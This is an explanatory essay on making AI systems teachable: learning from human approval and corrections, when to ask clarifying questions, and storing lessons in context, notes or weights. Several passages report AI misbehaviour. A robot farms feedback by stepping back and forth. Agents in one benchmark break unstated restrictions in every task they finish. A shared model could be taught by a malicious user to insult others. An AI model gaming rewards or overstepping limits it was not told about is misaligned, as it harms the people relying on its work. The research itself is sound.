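Giving approval takes the teacher almost no effort, but as Turing pointed out, it gives the pupil very little information. People also react a moment late, so the learner must work out which action a comment refers to. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method that lets people without programming skills train a software agent by signalling approval or disapproval as they watch it.

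TAMER learns a function *H*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*. Each comment becomes a training example, and the program allows for human delay by spreading the credit over recent actions. The agent then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead estimates the total reward that will follow an action:

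*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the immediate reward, *r*<sub>1</sub> the next one, and so on, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. TAMER in effect sets *γ* to zero. This would fail in chess if the only reward came at checkmate, but a human trainer has already looked ahead. She can frown at a move now because it will cause trouble ten moves later.

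A robot that maximises the sum of future human feedback can learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose a librarian gives a robot carrying a book +1 for each step towards the correct bin and −0.5 for each step away. The robot can step back and forward forever, gaining 0.5 with each pair of steps, and never deliver the book. A TAMER robot compares only the feedback for its next step, +1 or −0.5, so it walks straight to the bin.

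In tests on the video game *Tetris*, TAMER agents cleared more than 50 lines per game on average by their third game. They learned about ten times as fast as the best programs of the time that practised on their own, but programs that practised for much longer eventually played far better.

TAMER's results can only be as good as its trainer's judgement. The agent does not look ahead, so it cannot correct for a consequence she overlooked, and if she gets bored and stops commenting, it stops learning. Her feedback also doesn't specify which feature she is judging. If the librarian disapproves when the robot puts a stamped blue novel in the book sale, the program may lower its prediction of her approval for novels, blue covers or stamps, depending on how it describes books. More examples will eventually separate these, but a few words from the librarian would do so at once.

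### Correcting

When a teacher corrects a pupil, the pupil learns that something was wrong and usually gets a clue about why. Language models can read such clues directly and revise an answer in response to a comment through in-context learning, but the improvement normally ends with the conversation.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) tested how well models learn from a teacher's comments on hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. A student model gives an answer, and a program checks it. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model that has the correct solution comments on the mistake without revealing the solution, and the student tries again. The teacher gave the solution away in only about 0.3% of cases. GPT-5 made better use of the comments than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models and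 two smaller Gemini models left many problems unsolved after several rounds.

One transcript shows Gemini 2.5 Flash working on a differential equation. The teacher said that the model had probably gone wrong by assuming that the solution becomes small. The model reasoned about the comment, decided to keep its answer and repeated it word for word. After another comment, it repeated the answer again without any visible reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues call this a lack of "in-context plasticity". However, the second comment was partly responsible, because it suggested patching the wrong solution rather than abandoning it.

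They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning on such conversations about mathematics. The student got a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within a limited number of turns, and 0 otherwise. With a teacher's help, the trained model also did better in subjects it had not practised. Its score rose from 20.5% to 23.6% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, from 33.3% to 37.0% on competitive programming, and from 42% to 56% on linguistic puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced almost no gain on average. Two-thirds of the total improvement came from the linguistic puzzles, so the benefit elsewhere was modest.

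These scores count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a student can score higher just by having more tries. Klissarov and colleagues trained another version to criticise its own answers without seeing the solution, and it did better than the version with a well-informed teacher. Some of the gain may therefore come from the student revising its answers more readily, whether the prompt comes from a teacher or from itself.

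A companion study, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that models can use what a teacher tells them. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a small open model, on dialogues about 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and measured the model's error on the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. In a model trained on successful dialogues, the error fell as the conversation went on, while in the original model it showed no clear trend. A stronger teacher also helped the original model solve more problems, which would be hard to explain if the content of the comments made no difference.

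In all these experiments the teacher is another AI model, which can see the solution or test results and always replies. Feedback from real users is messier. In 2025 Liu and colleagues had a large model rewrite answers with and without users' comments, and an automatic scorer rated the versions written without them higher. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a similar result for a large model but traces it to a problem in the evaluation. It also finds that when the model rewrites with feedback, a larger share of its changes are to substance rather than style. A scorer with no information about what the user wanted may give the more polished answer a higher rating, and a teacher's correction often matters most when the pupil's answer already looks good.

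### What a child brings to the lesson

Sigaud and colleagues ask for much more than a pupil that responds to these four channels. They drew up a checklist of 19 properties from research on how adults teach children. It covers the learner, the tutor and their interaction, and includes learning from a few examples, following a teacher's gaze and showing the teacher what the learner has understood.

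The most demanding items concern the teacher's intention. A child treats a lesson as something a person chose to give, and considers who is giving it, to whom and why. This lets the child learn more than the teacher says or does. If a tutor picks out one block and holds it up, the child can infer that the block matters, because otherwise the tutor would have had no reason to show it. A program that treats demonstrations only as data would draw the same conclusion from a block the tutor brushed aside by accident.

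Sigaud and colleagues also want the learner to be autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals and learns to reach them using its own signals of success. They argue that a learner without goals depends on the teacher for every step, and that free play gives children some understanding of a situation before anyone teaches them about it. But they accept that an agent that decided everything for itself would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so they want teaching to influence which goals the learner chooses. In guided play, an adult does this by putting out interesting blocks and suggesting a tower when the child is ready to build one.

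One experiment they describe supports this combination. A simulated robot learns to arrange five blocks, and a program acting as tutor tracks which arrangements it has discovered. The tutor suggests an arrangement at the edge of what the robot knows, then one just beyond it that takes one more move. The robot also practises goals it has found itself. It learned best with a moderate amount of tutoring, and did worse when the tutor set every goal or none. The experiment used a small artificial world and an ideal tutor, so it would be rash to conclude that an office assistant needs goals of its own. The robot also pursued each suggestion immediately. Sigaud and colleagues note that a realistic learner would have to weigh the tutor's goals against its own, which a business may not want an office assistant to do much.

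None of the three block-moving and playground agents reviewed in detail could recognise that someone was trying to teach it, learn by watching others or work out why a teacher had chosen a particular signal. The review also described language proficiency as largely missing from the field. Language models have since changed that, but inferring what a teacher means remains difficult even when every word is familiar.

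### When a learner should ask

A single correction in the library shows why. An AI system that is learning the house rules puts an old novel in the book-sale bin. "Not that one, it has a stamp," says the librarian. The stamp is the library's own and dates from 1955, so her remark fits at least three rules. She may keep any book with a library stamp out of the sale, or only books with this library's stamp, or only books with an old stamp. The rules give different results for the next three donations:

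| Next donation | Any library stamp | This library's stamp | Old stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent thriller, stamped by another library | Keep out | Sell | Sell |
| 1930s atlas, stamped then by another library | Keep out | Sell | Keep out |
| Recent cookbook, stamped by this library | Keep out | Keep out | Sell |

Her choice of words gives the system some evidence about which rule she means. If the stamp's age mattered, she would probably have said "an old stamp". Suppose the three rules are equally likely beforehand, and that she would say just "a stamp" 90% of the time under the any-stamp rule, 40% under the own-stamp rule and 20% under the old-stamp rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each is its percentage divided by the total of 150, which gives 60%, 27% and 13%. The any-stamp rule is now the best guess, but there is still a 40% chance that it is wrong.

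The system asks, "Is that because it has any library's stamp, because it's ours, or because the stamp is old?" "Because it's ours," she replies. "It may be a loan that nobody returned." The system learns from her answer which rule applies and why. It can then infer that a book with this library's stamp and a second one reading "withdrawn" is probably fine to sell, which it couldn't have inferred from any of the three rules alone. Asking "Should I take it out of the sale?" would have taught the system nothing, because she had already answered that.

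Whether the system should ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose ten stamped books arrive each week and the wrong rule misplaces half of them. If the system has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong rule, it can expect to misplace two books a week (0.4 × 0.5 × 10), so a ten-second question is clearly worthwhile. If stamped books arrived only once a year, it would do better to guess. Asking about every book would leave the librarian with about as much work as sorting them herself.

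Timing matters as well. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reason that a clarification can save only the work that does not yet depend on the missing information. If *C*(*t*) is the share of actions up to time *t* that depended on it, the value of a clarification at time *t* is at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − *C*(*t*). They removed information from tasks for AI agents and supplied it at fixed points along the way. For a set of tool-use tasks, the table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

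| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given in full at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which inputs to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

A pupil should therefore ask about the goal almost immediately. Questions about inputs keep some of their value until about halfway through the task, partly because an agent can often find the right file by looking around. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results don't support this for every kind of information. In software repair tasks with a missing constraint, success was still 0.68 when the information arrived 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when it never arrived. Some of these averages rest on only a few cases.

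When Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question, on average, between 43% and 50% of the way through, which is far too late for questions about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task lacked some information, although an agent could succeed at some of them without it.

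Newer models still often proceed without asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses on tasks with vague or missing information. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the other, so how often a model asks depends heavily on the software around it. Wen and colleagues found that research agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that a question was incomplete. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Those answers generally lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice only the serious gaps.

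Developers can train models to ask clarifying questions. Cook and colleagues first added a training stage in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions. When they then tested the model on problems that revealed their details one piece at a time, it was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as before. Even without this stage, training on dialogues with a teacher raised the score on mathematics problems of this kind from 62.7% to 69.9%, still far below the 92.0% that the original model scored when it saw the whole problem at once. More questions are not always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for software tasks that learned to prefer relevant questions that a user can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1.

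The hardest case is a rule that the pupil has no reason to suspect. When Huang and colleagues left restrictions on the agents' actions unstated, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke an unstated restriction in every task they finished. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had answered the agents' questions in full, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with a missing restriction, because the agents seldom asked about restrictions. The library's 30 unpublished rules are mostly of this kind. A system that hasn't been told the rule about stamps will put the novel in the sale without asking, and it will learn of its mistake only if the librarian happens to be watching.

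## Keeping what was taught

Suppose the librarian does catch the mistake and explains that books with the library's own stamp stay out of the sale. The system moves the novel. Whether it still follows the rule next month depends on where it stores the lesson. The three places a language model can store it are the context window, notes that the system writes and later rereads, and the weights.

### Three places for a lesson

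Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a record of every token in the context window. For each token, the network stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key indicates when the token is relevant, and the value represents its content. To choose the next token, the network compares a third list, the query, with all the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The librarian's explanation stays available word for word, and the model can use it immediately. But the record grows with every token. Reading *n* tokens in the standard way takes about *n*<sup>2</sup>/2 comparisons, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many. When the conversation ends, the software normally discards the record.

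A model may also fail to find something that is still in its context window. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, Google, 2025) reports a test in which a small transformer had to find a random code hidden in a long text. It succeeded 78.0% of the time in 4,000 tokens but only 40.8% of the time in 16,000. Larger models can handle much longer texts, but they also have limits. The older OpenAI models GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens on a test of reasoning about facts scattered through a long text. In the library, a system with this weakness would put a stamped book in the sale even though the rule was earlier in the conversation. It would probably get it right once the librarian repeated the rule.

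The harness keeps notes in a file or database, so they outlast the conversation. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares a model that relies on these notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Notes need almost no storage space, but they take up part of the context window whenever the model reads them. If the model never wrote the note, or the search software misses it, the system behaves as if nobody had taught it. If a note is outdated, the system keeps applying a rule that the library has dropped.

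A lesson stored in the weights takes up no space in the context window and needs no search, because training has changed how the network responds. Storing it there takes examples, computing time and usually a separate set of weight changes for each customer. If all customers shared one model that learned from every conversation, a malicious user could teach it to insult the others. Training may also do the most damage to skills unrelated to the lesson. The system might sort stamped books correctly but write worse letters, and a librarian who checked only the sorting wouldn't notice.

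| | Context window | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the lesson gets there | The teacher's words go in directly | The model writes a summary, and the harness brings it back later | A training program adjusts the weights on examples |
| Main cost | Memory and computation, which grow with the text | Window space and searching in every session | Examples, computing time and tests of old abilities |
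| What the system loses | Everything, when the conversation ends | Whatever the model did not write down | Exact wording, and possibly unrelated skills |
| How failure shows | It overlooks something from earlier in the conversation | It acts as if untaught, or follows an outdated note | It gets worse at something else |

### Six months on the job

People often say that a new employee is not a net benefit for the first six months. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel considers whether a model could just hold those six months of experience in its context window.

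The answer depends on how much text the job produces. Suppose a system reads and writes 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) per working day, including documents, messages and its own reasoning. Over 120 working days, that is 24 million tokens. According to Transformer, several models in early 2026 had context windows of about 1 to 2 million tokens. Such a window would fill up in five to ten days, and the whole period would need 12 to 24 of them.

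If the system instead writes 2,000 tokens of notes a day, the notes total 240,000 tokens after 120 days, or 12% to 24% of a window. They are a hundred times shorter than the full record, so reading them in the standard way takes one ten-thousandth as many comparisons. Notes four times as long would still fit into 1 million tokens, but would leave little room for the day's work.

Current models therefore have room for six months of notes, provided that one token of notes can replace a hundred tokens of work. A rule that the librarian states in a sentence loses almost nothing when it is written down. For example, "Keep our own stamped books out of the sale unless they also say 'withdrawn'" takes about twenty tokens. Other lessons are harder to record. A volunteer who has handled several hundred old books knows how loose a binding must be before a book goes to repair, but writing "use your judgement"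 would not teach the next reader how to tell.

Notes also leave out details that seem unimportant at the time. A donor may mention in March that her brother is writing a history of the town, and this may matter only in September, when his name appears on a box of papers. The harness can keep the full record as well as the notes. At about four characters per token, 24 million tokens take up roughly 100 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. However, to find the remark in September, the system would have to recognize that the record might contain something useful and search for the right words.

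### Why new training can erase old skills

A system could avoid relying on notes by storing its experience in its weights. But a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes catastrophic forgetting to this sharing, because learning a new task changes weights that an old task depended on.

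The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old data with the new so that training favors weights that suit both and the old skills survive. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the amount of stored data has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Replay is also awkward for a customer who wants to teach someone else's model, because she doesn't have the developer's training data. The developer can go further and train a new network from scratch on all the data, old and new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common way of adding a substantial amount of new data, and notes that for a large language model it may cost millions of dollars each time.

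Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted to preserve old skills without storing the old data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), relies on the fact that a large network usually has many combinations of weights that perform a task equally well. One that suits the new task probably lies close to the one that suited the old task. EWC therefore trains the network on the new task but adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before:

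total error = error on the new task + sum over all weights of λ/2 · F<sub>i</sub> · (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>\*)<sup>2</sup>

- θ<sub>i</sub> is the present value of weight number *i*, and θ<sub>i</sub>\* is its value at the end of the old task. The penalty uses the square of the difference, so moving a weight twice as far costs four times as much.
- F<sub>i</sub>, the Fisher information, measures how much the weight matters to the old task. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the formula as the average of (∂ log *p* / ∂θ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If a small change in the weight would strongly affect that probability, F<sub>i</sub> is large.
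- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. At zero, nothing protects the old skill. If λ is very large, the network barely learns anything new. The factor of one half only affects the scale of λ.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. Suppose a network has only two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task. The new task has an error of (θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> − 4)<sup>2</sup>, which is zero when the weights add up to 4. Ordinary training would move both to 2. If F is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, and λ is 1, the total error is lowest when the first weight is about 1.02 and the second about 2.89. Their sum is 3.91, which nearly solves the new task, and the weight that matters more to the old task has hardly moved. If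 F were 10 for both, each would stop at about 1.29, and the network would learn the new task badly.

Experiments on handwritten digits followed the same pattern. The researchers created each new task by scrambling the pixels of all the images in a different way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally preserved the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

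"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" describes a network trained on ten Atari games in turn, with each game counting as 1 point if the network played at human level or better. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC) it learned several. But it also had a separate replay memory and a few weights of its own for each game, and EWC protected a game only after 20 million frames of practice, or about 93 hours at normal speed. An hour of corrections from a librarian provides far less data for working out which weights matter.

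Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, about 16.8 million in all, LoRA can add the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. These contain 262,144 trainable numbers, 1.6% as many as the original table. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly, so mistakes are easy to undo. Transformer compares the correction to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that no reasonable number of sticky notes would turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. LoRA doesn't guarantee that old skills survive while the correction is in use, because even a small correction affects the network's answers to other questions.

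### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network needs to stay good at learning new skills as well as preserve old ones. Dohare and colleagues call the decline in this ability to learn loss of plasticity. They demonstrated it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training a network to distinguish two kinds of object at a time, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images, and later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. The network reached up to 88% correct on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a network without hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

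In another experiment they trained a network on five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. They kept training it on the old kinds too, so that forgetting could not explain the result. At first, the earlier training helped. But after 40 kinds, the network began to fall behind one trained from scratch on the same images, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant learning to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, even though its surroundings had not changed.

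Many of the units (artificial neurons) in these networks had gone dormant, meaning they almost never produced any output. Others had become similar to one another. A new network starts with small random weights, which give its units varied responses that training can build on. Long training gradually reduces this variety.

Continual backpropagation restores it a little at a time. It trains the network in the ordinary way, but also keeps a running measure of how useful each unit is:

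new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The program occasionally resets the least useful unit. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. The program then exempts the new unit from resets for a fixed number of steps, because its utility starts at zero and it would otherwise be the next one reset. Resets are rare, happening about once every 200 training steps in one layer of 512 units.

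This removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-image-type experiment, and the ant kept improving throughout training. A simpler method that keeps weights small also worked well on ImageNet. However, Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. They also say the problem may not arise with only a few tasks. A system that learns 30 library rules would probably not have this problem, but one that updated its weights daily for years might.

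According to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, about the company the two men founded, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not show this. The ImageNet test measured how well the network learned each new pair, not how well it remembered earlier pairs, and the other image test kept the old material in training. Continual backpropagation avoids one kind of damage by resetting only little-used units, but ordinary training still changes the useful ones.

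Sutton has also proposed a broader design, OaK, that might address this. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a separate learned step size for every weight. A weight with a very small step size would hardly move, much like one held by a stiff spring in EWC. His claim is therefore reasonable to pursue, but it still needs a demonstration in which a large network learns many lessons and can still do what the early ones taught.

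### SEAL, a model that writes its own training material

The methods so far assume that someone has already turned the lesson into suitable training data, but a human teacher usually provides only an explanation or a short text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, MIT, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model produces the training data itself, as a student might rewrite lecture notes before an exam.

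SEAL works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A program trains the model on this text with LoRA, and the updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five for each passage, and the researchers train it to write more like the one that leads to the best answers. Two rounds with 50 passages each produced most of the gain.

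They tested SEAL with a model of 7 billion weights on questions about encyclopedia passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage at a time, and after training on 200 passages together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's own notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
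| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Training on SEAL's notes helped considerably, and slightly more than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The model still got more than half the questions wrong, even though Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that it could fully understand in its context window. For a short text that the system needs today, using the context window is clearly better than training.

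In a second test, a smaller model learned to choose its own training settings for abstract puzzles from the ARC collection. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 20% before it learned to choose and 0% without training on the puzzle. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as Zweiger and colleagues trained it on new ones, though its performance on them did not collapse. The method had no protection against forgetting, so this result does not show the best that weight updates can do. Testing one self-edit was slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of the outer loop took about six hours on two high-end processors. That loop also needed questions and answers for every passage, which most teachers don't supply. *Search over Self-Edit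 Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model chose only data and settings, while the method for changing its weights stayed fixed.

### Weights that change at different speeds

The Google paper on nested learning proposes changing the design of the network. Behrouz and colleagues observe that a transformer has parts that respond to every token and parts that never change after training. They propose using several blocks of weights that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly to new material but soon overwrite it. Slow blocks keep what they learn for longer and can help restore what a fast block has lost.

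They built a network called Hope on this principle and tested a related version on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that the model had to learn from material in its input. An ordinary model translated much worse when it received the two languages one after the other than when it learned each separately. The version with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's results on a single language. Versions of Hope also did better than EWC at learning up to 150 categories of customer requests step by step.

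The full Hope network replaces the transformer's exact record of earlier text with blocks that summarise it, which makes specific details harder to retrieve. When the researchers hid several codes in 16,000 tokens and asked for a particular one, Hope found it 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a transformer of similar size. A mixed version that kept the exact record did about as well as the transformer. A teachable system may likewise need both summaries and an exact record, because a summary of many lessons can lose details such as a shelf number.

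Behrouz and colleagues state that forgetting is not "solved" in general. They regard it as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size has to lose some information to store more. A transformer avoids this within its context window by keeping a growing record of its input, which is also why it runs out of space.

### Learning from its own better-informed answers

The most promising work of 2026 keeps existing networks and changes how they are trained. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model often performs a task well when it has an example in its context window. The model with the example then teaches the same model without it.

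In the library, the student version would see a description of a stamped novel and write a decision. The teacher version would see the same description along with an example of the librarian handling such a book, and compute the probability it assigns to each of the student's words. The training program would then adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After enough books, the student should make the librarian's decision without the example, because the lesson would be stored in its weights instead of the context window.

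The method measures the distance between student and teacher as the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the student gives "sell" a probability of 0.8 and "keep" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The distance is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The distance is zero when their probabilities match.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate the librarian's exact words, even if it would never have used them. Self-distillation corrects answers that the student wrote itself, as DAgger does with a robot's movements. This usually takes smaller changes, which tend to do less damage to other skills. In a test of choosing the right software tool, a model fine-tuned on demonstrations ended up 1.26 nats from the original, while the teacher was 0.68 nats away. The teacher also chose the right tool every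 time, compared with 42% for the model without a demonstration. The perfect score is less impressive because each demonstration answered the same question the teacher was asked. But Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found sound reasoning in all of them, so it was not merely copying.

They then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in sequence. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the others, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. This is some of the best evidence so far that a language model can add skills to its weights without losing earlier ones. However, the experiment covered only three skills, and the model learned from large sets of prepared examples rather than from a person's corrections over a few hours.

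Many researchers explain such results by saying that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) calls this kind of training structurally aligned with the aim of avoiding forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which reinforcement learning, which also uses the model's own attempts, substantially reduces forgetting.

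Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, dispute that this is necessary. Their paper, from October 2026, argues that ordinary fine-tuning learns something useful from other people's examples but applies it badly. They propose a method called grafting:

1. Take an earlier version of the model, from before the developer trained it to be an assistant, and fine-tune it on the new material.
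2. Subtract its old weights from its new ones to find out what changed.
3. Multiply the changes by a number between 0 and 1, and add them to the finished model.
4. If the new material is very different from what the model usually does, first remove the roughly 1% of changes that would affect its old behaviour most. The Fisher information from EWC identifies them.

They use a simple model to explain why it helps to start from an earlier version. Suppose a network has one part for an old task and another for a new task, and a share ε of the new material mistakenly goes to the old part. Training then changes the old part ε/(1 − ε) times as much as the new one. If ε is 0.1, the ratio is 0.11, but if later training on the old task has raised ε to 0.4, the ratio is 0.67. A finished assistant has had much of this later training, so new lessons interfere more with what it already does. In a 2026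 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan discusses the related hypothesis that training may be able to change the relevant weights more selectively if the task can be identified from the model's context.

In tests on hard mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues found that scaling down the changes was enough to remove self-distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. When a model learned from material it had produced, grafting roughly doubled its score on new problems and improved its results on older competition problems. The problems were hard for the model to begin with, so it may still fail many of them even with double the score.

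This does not quite refute Shenfeld and colleagues. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes their method, which aims to add new knowledge, from a close relative designed for problems with known answers, and the mathematics tests resemble the second method. Grafting requires an earlier version of the model, which customers of a closed system can't access. Its training sets contained about 1,000 to 1,500 problems, and both approaches need far more material than the librarian's 50 corrections.

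### Whether the weights have to change

Some researchers think these difficulties matter little, because a model with a long enough context window and broad enough training won't need to change its weights after release. Patel presents their case on the Dwarkesh Podcast before disagreeing with it. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks in thousands of simulated settings, and they expect this to produce a general ability to plan, recover from errors and learn within a session. Patel roughly estimates that models need about a million times as much training experience as humans, but developers pay for this training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. If a model can learn a job from what is in its context window, and the window becomes long enough, it doesn't need to store the lesson anywhere else.

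There is good evidence for part of this. SEAL's model understood passages in its context window but answered fewer than half the questions about them when it had only its weights to rely on. Klissarov and colleagues found that training a model on conversations about mathematics also made it better at using a teacher's comments on linguistic puzzles, which suggests that training can improve the ability to learn within a session. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in a Transformer article, argues that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human continual learning. According to the same article, models have already taken over much of software engineering without continual learning.

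Patel's first objection is that many jobs cannot be rehearsed. Reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical settings and a program can check the results. This is easy with software but much harder with ordinary websites. Success is just as easy to check there, but a shop such as Amazon would block a thousand bots trying out its checkout page. He thinks this is partly why models have been slower to learn to operate a computer than to program one. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but they cannot copy an election, a court case or a new company and run it a thousand times. The result may take years to arrive, and the same situation will not occur again, so a system has to learn such things from a small amount of real experience.

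The argument shows why sample efficiency matters, but it doesn't show that the lesson has to be stored in the weights. A model that learned quickly from a single lost court case could keep what it learned in its notes. Patel acknowledges that it is an open question whether broad training will produce such a model. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may do worse on long contexts if they trained on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark could equally mean that developers should train on longer contexts.

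His second objection is that a record that grows with every lesson from every user eventually becomes unmanageable. He points out that humans instead compress experience, which loses detail but helps them see what different cases have in common. He adds that 30% to 50% of a developer's computing power goes to running models for users, and that what those models learn about real work does little to improve the next model. According to Patel's summary in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton goes further, arguing that no amount of scaling will let language models learn on the job and that they will need a new architecture.

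The full record of the six-month job would not fit into current windows, which supports Patel's argument, but it is less clear whether that argument applies to notes. Notes also compress the record, and they are probably sufficient for one library's 30 rules. The librarian can also read, correct and delete them, whereas a change to the weights is hard to inspect and would make earlier safety tests less informative. The case for changing the weights is stronger when the lesson is a matter of judgement built up over hundreds of cases, such as judging the state of a binding, or when a developer wants one model to benefit from the experience of millions of users.

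The definition of a teachable system does not specify where the system stores its lessons. A buyer can therefore accept one that stores them as notes, if it still handles new cases correctly weeks later. But she should ask what happens when the notes grow long or contradict each other, or when she needs a rule that nobody thought to write down.

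## Learning by acting and exploring

A system can sometimes discover an unwritten rule on its own. The librarian has never said how loose a binding must be before a book goes to repair, but suppose the repair workshop sends back any book that doesn't need work. The system could send a few doubtful books and work out the limit from which ones came back, without taking up the librarian's time.

To compare actions before taking one, a system has to predict what each will do. Researchers call the part that makes these predictions a world model. It estimates *M*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), the probability of each next situation given the present situation and an action. Watching is not always enough to build such a model. For example, a system in a bookshop run by volunteers may notice that books with dust jackets sell faster, but perhaps the volunteers put jackets only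 on books in good condition. If the system puts jackets on a random half of the next hundred books, it can find out whether the jackets make a difference.

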